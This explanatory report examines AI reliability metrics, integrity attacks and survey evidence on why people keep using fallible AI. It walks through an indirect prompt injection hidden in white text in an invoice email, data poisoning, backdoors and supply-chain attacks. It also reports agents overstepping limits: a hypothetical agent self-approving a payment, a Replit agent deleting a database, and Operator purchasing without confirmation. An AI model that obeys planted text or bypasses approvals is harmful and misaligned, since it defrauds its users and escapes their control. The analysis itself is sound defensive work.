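# Why unreliable AI systems stay in use, and what integrity attacks do to their deployment

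## What unreliability and integrity attacks are

An AI system is unreliable when its users cannot count on it to do the same task properly each time, or cannot predict when it will go wrong. In an integrity attack, someone deliberately tampers with the system, or with the material it reads or learns from, to make it produce wrong outputs or take wrong actions. Both problems affect software that firms and private users already use every day, including large language models and the agents that developers build on them. Large language models learn from huge bodies of text how to produce more text. Agents also act through tools, for instance by sending mail, running code or moving money.

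Suppose a building firm uses an agent to read and pay suppliers' invoices. The agent misreads a timber merchant's scanned invoice for £1,480 as £1,840, and the firm overpays by £360. A week later, the agent pays £9,500 for an emailed invoice from a supplier that does not exist. Below the email's signature, in white text on a white background, the sender had told any AI system reading the message that the finance director had approved the bill and wanted it paid that day.

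The two losses look alike in the accounts, but the misreading was an accident. It was caused by a smudged scan, and a similar error might have favoured the firm. The false invoice was written by an attacker, who chose the amount, the timing and the account that received the money, and who can send the same email to every other firm with the same agent. The firm can estimate next year's misreadings fairly well from past ones, but past frauds are a much poorer guide because their number depends on how many people try and what they have learned in the meantime.

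Researchers mostly study unreliability and integrity attacks separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines an integrity violation as an attack that forces a system to misperform against its intended objectives and to produce what the attacker wants, and it excludes ordinary inaccuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents behave under natural variation and incidental faults, but excludes attacks. The building firm could not use either work alone to determine how often its agent will pay the wrong sum.

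Real cases do not always fit into one category. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) examined more than 200 incidents from a public database and separated intentional harm, which includes attacks on AI systems, from unintentional harm, which includes AI failures and failures of human oversight. She warns that intention is a spectrum and that several mechanisms can operate at once. The false invoice would involve both an attack and a failure of human oversight if a clerk glanced at the payment list and missed the unknown supplier.

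### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the average share of tasks a system gets right. Reliability covers what this average doesn't show. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacture and process control handle reliability, and drew four properties from these fields. A reliable system behaves the same way when it repeats a task (consistency). It keeps working when conditions change a little (robustness). It gives a usable signal when it is likely to fail (predictability), and when it fails, the damage stays small (limited harm, which they call safety in a deliberately narrow sense).

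Average accuracy is not enough to tell how much checking a system needs. Suppose two invoice readers each get about 90% of 1,000 invoices right. Reader A gets all 100 handwritten invoices wrong and all the printed ones right. Reader B fails on about one invoice in ten with no pattern, and running it again produces a different hundred or so errors. A clerk who knows Reader A's pattern can catch every mistake by checking the 100 handwritten invoices. If she checks 100 of Reader B's invoices at random, she catches about ten mistakes and misses about ninety, so she has to check all 1,000 to be sure of catching every one.

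The consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use reflects this difference. For each task, let *p* be the share of repeated runs in which the system succeeds. The task then scores (2*p* − 1)², and the system's score is the average over all tasks. Reader A has a *p* of 1 on printed invoices and 0 on handwritten ones, so it scores 1 on both. Failing every time counts as perfectly consistent because one can plan around it. Reader B has a *p* of 0.9 everywhere and scores 0.8², or 0.64, given enough runs. Its chance of reading any one invoice correctly five times in a row is 59%.

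B does have one advantage. If its errors are truly independent, the firm can run each invoice three times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 97% of the time. This wouldn't help with A, which would make the same hundred mistakes every time.

Predictability has two parts that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. Suppose B attaches a confidence of 90% to every reading. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, since nine in ten of its readings are right. But the clerk can't use it to decide which invoices to check, because right and wrong readings carry the same number. That requires discrimination, meaning that correct readings get higher confidence than wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues combine both parts in a Brier score, here one minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. B still scores 0.91, even though its confidence doesn't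 discriminate at all. A reader like A that reported full confidence on print and none on handwriting would score 1.

To measure robustness, they compare accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones. They inject faults such as tool timeouts, alter the format of dates and data fields, and reword the instruction without changing its meaning. An agent fails the rewording test if it pays a bill when told to "pay the timber merchant" but stalls at "settle the timber merchant's account". Security researchers often use "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand attack, which is a different property. According to Vassilev and colleagues, systems that developers optimise for accuracy alone tend to do worse against attackers.

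Harm needs separate treatment because an average can hide a severe breach. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a harm score by multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those breaches, then subtracting the product from 1. A low-severity breach counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If the firm's agent breaks a rule in two payments out of a hundred, with one low-severity breach and one high, it scores 0.9875, even though the high-severity breach may have emptied the account. The researchers therefore keep the harm score out of their overall reliability figure, which averages only consistency, predictability and robustness. They concede that these choices are subjective and that reliability could be divided up in other ways.

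How much reliability a user needs depends on who acts on the output. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person approves its work, but unacceptable when it runs alone.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Computer security traditionally protects three properties of a system, which Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer explain in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025). Confidentiality prevents unauthorised access. Availability means that the system is running when people need it. Integrity means that information is accurate, unaltered and consistent across systems and over time. An intruder who copies the building firm's list of suppliers' bank details breaches confidentiality, and one who crashes the agent on payday attacks availability. The false invoice attacks integrity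 because it makes the agent do the wrong thing, even though the agent keeps running and need not reveal any secret.

The essay uses "integrity failure" for accidents as well as attacks. Its examples of accidents include the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $328 million spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds. An integrity attack is an integrity failure that someone causes deliberately.

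NIST's taxonomy keeps the threefold scheme with small changes. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "privacy" instead of the traditional "confidentiality", and for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) they add a fourth aim, misuse, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system. They also classify attacks by aim separately from technique, because one technique can serve several aims. For example, a hidden line in an email can make an agent pay a false bill, forward private messages to a stranger, or carry out a long, pointless task before it answers anyone.

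### How attackers tamper with a system

In what NIST calls an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Such attacks are the oldest concern in work on image recognition. Researchers have used them to make classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. This works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. NIST's taxonomy calls this form indirect, to distinguish it from direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. When the planted text leads an agent to take harmful actions, NIST calls it agent hijacking. The white letters in the invoice email are an example of indirect prompt injection.

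In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from or a collection of documents it consults later. Developers of large models gather training text from across the internet, and some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a lapsed address and put new content there. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. They also mention a 2008 attack on spam filters.

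A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular signal triggers. The firm's agent might handle every invoice properly except those with a certain phrase in the footer, which it pays without checking. Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, but they can also change the model directly. Researchers have built backdoors that survived later safety training.

Compromised software components reach the victim through a supplier. The attacker tampers with a library, a plug-in or a ready-made model, and everyone who installs it installs the fault too. Schneier on Security gives an example from ordinary software, the 2020 attack on the American company SolarWinds. Russian hackers put malicious code into a product that went out to 18,000 customers, and the code stayed undetected for 14 months.

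These categories overlap, and a single attack may belong to two or three of them. For a firm that buys an agent, the practical difference is where it could look for an attack. It can inspect an email, but a backdoor in a purchased model sits in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues point out that organisations may be unable to audit these weights as they would audit open-source code. Reliability in the everyday sense does not offer protection either, because the more consistent an agent is, the more likely it is to follow a planted instruction again after following it once.

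### Acting beyond authority without an attacker

An agent can also fail by exceeding its authority, without any slip or attack. Suppose the building firm tells its agent to clear all overdue bills by Friday. One bill, for £20,000, is large enough to need a manager's approval, but the agent happens to have access to the approval page, so it approves the bill itself and pays. It has read the bill correctly, the firm owed the money, and nobody has tampered with anything.

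Rabanser and colleagues cite two comparable incidents involving real agents. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user. They treat both as unreliability, and their harm score counts violations of such limits. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public call for comments, classes this kind of behaviour as a security issue. Alongside attacks and planted backdoors, it lists the risk that an uncompromised model may still threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity. One of its examples is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal terms of its goal in a way its designers did not intend.

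Both classifications are defensible, and it can be hard to tell from the outside whether an agent misunderstood a limit or overrode it. The case should still be classed separately because it needs a different remedy. An approval page that the agent could not open would have stopped the £20,000 payment, while better reading comprehension or a filter for hostile emails would not have.

### Trust, reliance and adoption

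None of this determines whether people will use such a system. Everyday language also blurs the differences between trust, reliance and adoption. Trust is the belief that a system will perform as needed. Reliance is acting on its output, with or without that belief. Adoption is taking the system into regular use, and it is measured by what people do rather than what they say about the system.

In the building firm, people can trust the agent, rely on it or adopt it without doing all three. The bookkeeper thinks the agent is careless, yet on the last day of the month she releases its forty payments unread because she has no time to read them, so she relies on it without trusting it. Her colleague runs every invoice through the agent and then checks each total against the paper, so he has adopted it but barely relies on it. The director trusts it completely but has never opened it.

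The same split may exist in practice. Rabanser and colleagues cite a study of over 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI. They also observe that AI coding assistants are widely used despite imperfect reliability, which they attribute to programmers reviewing the code before it takes effect. The two observations may concern different people, so they do not prove that anyone both distrusts a tool and uses it.

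*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to NIST's call for comments widely agreed that security concerns are a barrier to the adoption of agents. This is evidence of what people who chose to reply believe about adoption, and the number of agents in daily use could still rise.

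## How unreliable deployed systems are, and how widely they are used

Between early 2024 and mid-2026, developers released AI models that solved many more tasks than their predecessors but were only slightly more reliable. In roughly the same years, the share of programmers using AI tools rose from under half to about four in five, and about half of American adults started using chatbots. Few of these users trust the output unconditionally.

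### Reliability has risen less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA consists of 165 tasks for a general assistant, which may have to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent talks to customers and can issue refunds and change or cancel bookings. Another team had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

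Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero where the model allowed it. Results can still vary at this setting because of rounding differences and the changing load on the provider's servers. For the robustness tests, they reworded each instruction in five ways and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They calculated twelve metrics from the results.

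Outcome consistency is the (2*p* − 1)² score from the invoice example, averaged over all tasks. Suppose an airline's agent handles four requests five times each, and gets them right 5, 5, 4 and 2 times. It succeeds in 16 of 20 runs, so its accuracy is 80%. The four requests score 1, 1, 0.36 and 0.04, so its consistency is 0.60. Another agent that gets the same requests right 5, 5, 5 and 1 times also has an accuracy of 80%, but its consistency is 0.84 because all its failures are on one request.

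The agent with the lower score solves all four requests at least once, but only two of them every time. Anyone who saw only its successful runs would overrate it. Rabanser and colleagues found the same gap in real models, which often failed to repeat a success. Their consistency scores may be slightly too high because they are based on only five runs. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should have a consistency of zero, but over five runs it would score 0.2 on average.

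Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that consistent behaviour is easier on τ-bench because its customer service tasks are more structured, though they accept that task difficulty or the test procedure may also contribute.

Calibration improved noticeably and recent models broke rules less often, but outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most models handled failing tools well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. On GAIA, the newest models were no better than older ones at assigning higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones, and some were worse. The most common rule violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

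Faulty tests could make agents look less reliable than they are. For example, an agent that confidently solves a task will seem overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Accuracy and predictability were better on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set, but consistency and robustness weren't reliably better. Bad answer keys therefore don't explain why the same agent succeeds on one run and fails on the next.

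Users can be better off with a newer model even if it is less consistent. If an older model always failed a task and a newer one solves it in four runs out of five, the consistency score drops from 1 to 0.36, but almost anyone would prefer the newer model. Users of recent models probably encounter fewer errors than they did in 2024, but they still have trouble predicting where errors will occur.

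The study covered only two kinds of work, with one agent program for each, and used an AI model to judge rule violations. The newest models it tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Its findings may not hold for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which their developers released or announced in September 2026.

People who use AI at work complain of similar problems. In its large annual survey of people who write code, the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow (2025) found that 66% had been frustrated by AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Only 4% had encountered no problems. A nearly correct program can be more troublesome than an obviously broken one, because the programmer first has to discover that something is wrong.

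### Programmers use AI more but trust it conditionally

Stack Overflow began asking about AI tools in 2023, when 44% of respondents used them. The share rose to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The 84% that news reports often give for 2025 includes the 5% who only planned to use AI. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reported that about 17% said they used no AI tools in 2026, which would put use at about 83%.

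The 2026 figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones because Stack Overflow changed its survey. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that respondents previously said whether they used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026 they ticked the kinds of AI tools or agents they used at work. Stack Overflow also stopped asking whether they were developers by profession, so the group counted as professional is different too.

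Trust in AI tools fell while their use rose, at least until 2025. Tech.co's *Survey* reported that the share of respondents who trusted the tools' accuracy dropped from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, and TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI* reported that distrust rose from 31% to 46%. Some accounts put trust in 2025 at 29%, and ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives both 29% and 33%. The published answers support 33%, since 3.1% of respondents trusted the tools highly and 29.6% trusted them somewhat, which adds up to 32.7%.

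Stack Overflow says it added a neutral answer to this question in 2025, which redistributed the responses. The new option might explain some of the fall in trust, but it should also have drawn people away from distrust, which rose by 15 percentage points. The 2024 shares for trust and distrust also add up to only 74%, so about a quarter of respondents had already chosen neither.

In 2025, about 46% of respondents distrusted AI tools, including some who avoided AI altogether. Only 21.5% did not use the tools, and nearly the same number of people answered both questions, so roughly a quarter of respondents or more must have been using tools they distrusted.

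In 2026, Stack Overflow replaced the trust scale with a choice of statements. Stack Overflow (2026) published these results from 14,304 respondents:

| Trust in AI output at work | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
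| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up every answer that expresses some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison is unsound because a programmer who somewhat distrusted AI in 2025 could easily have chosen the statement about verification in 2026 without changing her mind. Even a sceptic can trust an answer she has checked. The 31% also doesn't match the 2025 results. Trust may have recovered in 2026, but comparing answers to these two questions can't establish that.

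The 6.6% may also understate, perhaps by a lot, the share of respondents who let AI influence important decisions. Each respondent could choose only one statement, though one was about checking and others were about the stakes. A programmer who uses AI for an important decision and checks its answer carefully might well choose the statement about verification. The popularity of that statement suggests that the effort of checking matters a great deal to whether a fallible tool is worth using.

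Programmers are also selective about the work they give to AI, and resist using it most where a mistake could reach a running system. In 2025, Stack Overflow reported that 76% had no plans to use it for deploying and monitoring software, 69% for project planning, 59% for committing and reviewing code (the last steps before a change becomes part of a program), and 29% for writing code. These percentages are probably too high, because Stack Overflow appears to have calculated them only among the 25,349 respondents who ruled out at least one task. Its published counts imply that, of everyone who answered, about 65% ruled out AI for deployment and monitoring, 59% for planning, 50% for committing and reviewing, and 25% for writing code.

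The pattern was similar a year later, although the question was again different. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), programmers who developed with AI mainly used it to generate code in areas they already knew (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or repair the production systems that customers depend on. Even so, the use of AI agents rose from 31% of respondents in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller survey that Stack Overflow ran in April 2026.

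Sonar, a company that sells software for controlling code quality, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), a Japanese report on the survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. At least 48% of the developers therefore neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it. This result needs some caution because Sonar has a commercial interest in finding that people check too little, and people who lack full trust in the code may doubt it only slightly.

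Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, collected responses from 28,945 developers for its 2026 survey. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, a Chinese report on the results, 96% of employed developers used at least one AI tool at work. Among regular users, 76% said they developed software faster, yet 58% of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing what AI produced. Both can be true if AI saves more time in writing code than it adds in reviewing it. The figures on speed and reviewing are based on developers' own impressions, not measured times.

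### The public uses AI despite its worries

AI use is less common among workers in general than among programmers. In Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans' views of artificial intelligence* (2026), 21% of American workers said in September 2025 that at least some of their work was done with AI, up from 16% the year before. Another 65% said they did not use it much or at all in their jobs.

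Chatbots have spread further. A Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026 found that 49% used them, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them daily, according to WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) notes that the question had changed. Pew previously asked whether people had *ever* used a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. The growth is too large to dismiss because of these changes, but its exact size is uncertain.

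Many of these people don't trust what they read. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reported that only 21% of respondents in the same poll trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. More than three-quarters trusted it only some of the time or hardly ever.

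The same 1,397 people answered both questions, so their answers help show whether the users and the doubters are different people. Even if everyone in the 21% who trust AI most of the time had used it for research, another 30% of adults would have used it for research without trusting it that much. The true share is probably larger, and the margin of error, 3.3 percentage points, is too small to explain it away.

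General worries about AI seem to make little difference to how often people use it. In a US survey published by YouGov in October 2026 and summarised by Search Engine Journal, 55% of people with at least one concern about using AI used it weekly, compared with 61% of people with none. Only 11% of adults had no concerns, so the estimate for them is less certain, and the six-point difference might be partly due to chance.

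This comparison combines very different worries. Privacy and security were the most common, at 63%, while 46% worried about the reliability or accuracy of AI's output. Someone who worries about their medical data but believes everything a chatbot tells them counts as concerned. Comparing people who doubt AI's accuracy with people who don't would better test whether unreliability discourages use, and it could show a wider gap.

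British figures show a similar pattern. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* found that 38% of adults were very concerned about people becoming dependent on AI. Of this group, 68% used AI tools at least occasionally and 21% used them every day. Despite their concern, they used AI about as much as the population as a whole.

Concern about AI hasn't risen and fallen with use over time either. In 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. The share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it was 52% again in June 2026. Chatbot use grew by about half between 2024 and 2026, while concern stayed almost level.

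Concern about AI has grown more among young adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* shows that 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited in 2026, up from 31% in 2021. The share who were more excited fell from 25% to 11%. Adults under 50 are also more likely than older people to use chatbots, so growing familiarity has not made these age groups less worried. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found a similar pattern between countries. People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future.

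These worries may have little to do with whether a chatbot answers correctly. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 49% said it was bad for them personally and 50% said it was good for them (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). A truck driver can fear that AI will take his job and still find it useful for planning a holiday. Polls about the pace of AI or its effect on society therefore add less to the puzzle than Quinnipiac's question about trusting information.

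### Why surveys can't explain the pattern

Respondents to Stack Overflow's survey choose to take part, and the company recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list. Our World in Data warns that frequent visitors are more likely to see the survey, so the results may not represent programmers in general. AI could make this problem worse, because programmers who have stopped visiting the site now that AI answers their questions are less likely to see the survey. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions. National polls have less of this problem because pollsters try to reach a cross-section of adults.

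People may also use AI without choosing to. A programmer may use an AI assistant because her employer requires it, and someone looking up a train time may read an AI summary because the search engine put it at the top of the page. Search Engine Journal suggests that many people encounter AI answers inside products they already use. A pollster who asks only about use will count the programmer and the traveler alongside someone who pays for a chatbot and uses it every day.

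How often people use AI is also weak evidence of how much they rely on it. The bookkeeper's colleague in the building firm used the agent for every invoice but barely relied on it, while an accountant who asks a chatbot about tax rules four times a year may depend on it heavily. Most of the surveys record how often people use AI, but few record how often they act on its output without checking it.

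In these surveys, people who use AI more often view it more favorably, but the reason is unclear. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in the company's 2025 survey, compared with 30% of weekly users. YouGov found in 2026 that 52% of weekly users considered AI's effect on society positive, compared with 6% of people who never used it. Perhaps people come to trust AI by using it and learning where it works, or perhaps those who already trusted it use it more. YouGov's analyst cautioned that he could not tell from his data which explanation was right.

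Average trust among users can change even when nobody's opinion does. If 100 people try a chatbot and 50 of them trust it, average trust is 50%. If half of the doubters then stop using it, 50 of the remaining 75 users trust it, and the average rises to 67%. The average falls when an employer gives the tool to reluctant staff who don't trust it.

People can trust AI more and still doubt its accuracy. In another survey, YouGov found that 82% of avid AI users trusted it at least somewhat, compared with 69% of all users, but avid users were also more likely to worry about its accuracy (63% compared with 59%). They may have seen more mistakes because they use AI more, or people with demanding work may both use it heavily and care more about errors. To test these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people as they start, continue or stop using AI, or randomly choose who gets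 the tools.

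## When a tool that makes mistakes is still worth using

A fallible tool is worth using if the work it saves outweighs the checking it needs and the harm from errors that slip through. This can be true even if users don't trust the tool. Without calculating anything, they may notice that it speeds up some jobs and causes problems in others. Making the comparison explicit shows why the same tool can suit one job and not another.

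### The expected gain from one task

Suppose the building firm is deciding whether to give a certain kind of task to its agent or leave it to the bookkeeper. Let *v* be what the firm saves when the agent gets the task right, and *p* the agent's error rate (the consistency measure earlier used the same letter for the success rate). Checking a result costs *c*, the verification cost. The check catches a share *d* of the errors, and each error it misses costs the firm *L*. The expected gain per task is

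*G* = (1 − *p*)*v* − *c* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

In the last term, *p*(1 − *d*) is the chance that the agent makes an error and the check misses it. If the check catches an error, the bookkeeper does the task by hand, so the firm saves nothing and loses only the cost of the check. When *G* is zero, the firm would do just as well without the agent.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent gets one task in ten wrong, and each correct result saves the firm £10. Checking a result costs £2 and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs £100. Correct results then save an average of £9 per task. The check costs £2 and missed errors cost another £2 on average (0.1 × 0.2 × £100), which leaves a gain of £5. If nobody checks, the firm still saves £9 but loses £10 to errors, so it is £1 per task worse off than it would be without the agent.

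The result depends heavily on the cost of a missed error. With everything else unchanged:

| Cost of a missed error | Gain per task, unchecked | Gain per task, checked |
|---|---|---|
| £5 | £8.50 | £6.90 |
| £25 | £6.50 | £6.50 |
| £100 | −£1 | £5 |
| £350 | −£26 | £0 |
| £1,000 | −£91 | −£13 |

The agent is worth using for drafts but not for payments, although its error rate is the same for both. A clumsy sentence in a draft letter might cost the firm £5, so a separate check would waste money. A payment to the wrong account might cost £1,000, and the firm would lose money by using the agent even with a check. Programmers who let AI write code but keep it away from live systems may be making a similar calculation.

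For payments, a better check would help more than a better agent. Halving the error rate to 5% would still leave the firm losing £2.50 per payment, but with a £2 check that caught 99% of errors, it would gain £6.

Checking can also stop being worth its cost as a tool becomes more accurate. A check pays for itself only if its cost, *c*, is less than *pdL*, the average loss it prevents. When a missed error costs £100, the error rate must be above 2.5% for checking to pay. At 2%, the firm gains £7.80 per task without checking and £7.40 with it, so it does better not to check, even though every error then gets through.

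The model counts only losses that fall on the firm, though customers or suppliers may bear some of them. It treats *d* as fixed, though people may check less carefully over time. It also assumes that errors occur at random, which is not true of errors an attacker causes. Finally, it treats a 1% chance of losing £100,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of £1,000, though a £100,000 loss could bankrupt a small firm.

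### What an average error rate hides

The two invoice readers described earlier both got about 90% of 1,000 invoices right. If a correct reading saves the firm £10 and a missed error loses it £100, using either reader unchecked loses an average of £1 per invoice. But Reader A made all its mistakes on handwriting. A clerk who knows this can give it the 900 printed invoices and do the other 100 by hand, and the firm then gains £9,000 without checking any of the reader's work. Reader B's errors have no pattern, so the clerk can't sort its invoices this way.

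Users of real AI systems often don't know which kind of reader they have. An AI may answer one question correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this "jagged intelligence". In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans works out what it would mean for adoption. He treats it as an information problem, because users see a system's average quality but not its reliability on the task in front of them.

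Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at certain points, which are scattered at random. Between two of these known points, it estimates along a straight line joining their answers. The true answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path on which even a small step can change the answer. The estimates are therefore good near a known point and worst in the middle of a gap. In a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is zero at either end, rises to *X*/4 in the middle and averages *X*/6.

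A user who relies on the AI gains 1 − (expected squared error / *q*), and one who doesn't gains nothing. Here *q* is the user's tolerance for error, which is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to check. Users know *q* but can't see how far their task lies from a known point.

Gans compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, where the long spans sag. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the walk on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Similarly, long gaps between known points contain more tasks than short ones. If the known points are scattered at random, the average task lies in a gap twice as long as the average gap.

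Gans predicts that managers who buy AI systems based on benchmarks will adopt them too readily, because benchmarks can understate the error users experience. Suppose the average gap has length 1. A benchmark that asks one question per gap finds an average error of 1/6, but users experience an average error of 1/3. A manager whose staff have a tolerance of 1/4 would conclude from the benchmark that the AI gains them 1/3 per task, when in use it loses them 1/3 per task.

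The same staff could also use the AI too little. If they knew only its true average error, they would be right to refuse it. But Gans's formulas imply that if they could see the likely error on each task, they would use the AI for about half their tasks and gain an average of 0.26 per task, counting the tasks they did themselves as zero.

People with a higher tolerance make a different mistake by using the AI for everything. With a tolerance of 1/2, this is better than not using it at all, but it includes tasks in the middle of long gaps, where the AI does more harm than good. Some users will also misjudge where the gaps are, giving the AI tasks it does badly and doing the ones it does well themselves.

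Gans shows how learning from experience can stall. Suppose the bookkeeper tried the agent on handwritten invoices two years ago, got nonsense and never tried again. If a new version reads handwriting perfectly, she won't find out, because she learns only from the tasks she gives it. Gans calls this the abstention trap. A better AI is also not necessarily less jagged. Doubling the number of known points halves the average gap between them, but the long gaps stay just as long relative to the short ones.

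These predictions come from assumptions, not measurements. Gans cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. This supports the premise that reliability is uneven, but it doesn't establish how often people adopt too much or too little. The doubling depends on the known points being randomly spaced and would vanish if they were evenly spaced. The abstention trap depends on updates never making the AI worse at anything. Gans accepts that if they sometimes do, slow adoption could be sensible even for a well-informed user.

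### Whether users know what they gain

Both models are based on the assumption that people can judge what a tool does for them on average, even if they can't judge each task. The programmers in a randomised trial in early 2025 got this badly wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years and paid them $150 an hour (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

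The programmers listed real tasks from their projects, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and ran Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

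The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They could tell which tasks would take longer, but not whether using AI would save time.

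Screen recordings and usage data help explain the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also lost more time on tasks they knew well. In the expected-gain formula, *c* was high and *v* was low, because an expert on familiar code would have been quick without help. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this setting, and think AI could have saved a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

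A slower tool can still be worth using if it makes the work easier. Some participants found programming with AI less tiring, and many kept using Cursor after the trial even though it had slowed them down. Trading speed for ease would help explain this, but the researchers could not tell how far people were doing so.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

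The researchers consider these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, though METR had also cut the rate to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. Suppose AI saves a programmer 5% of her time on six tasks and 50% on four others of equal length. If she withholds those four, the trial records a saving of 5% instead of the true 23%. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their time hard to measure.

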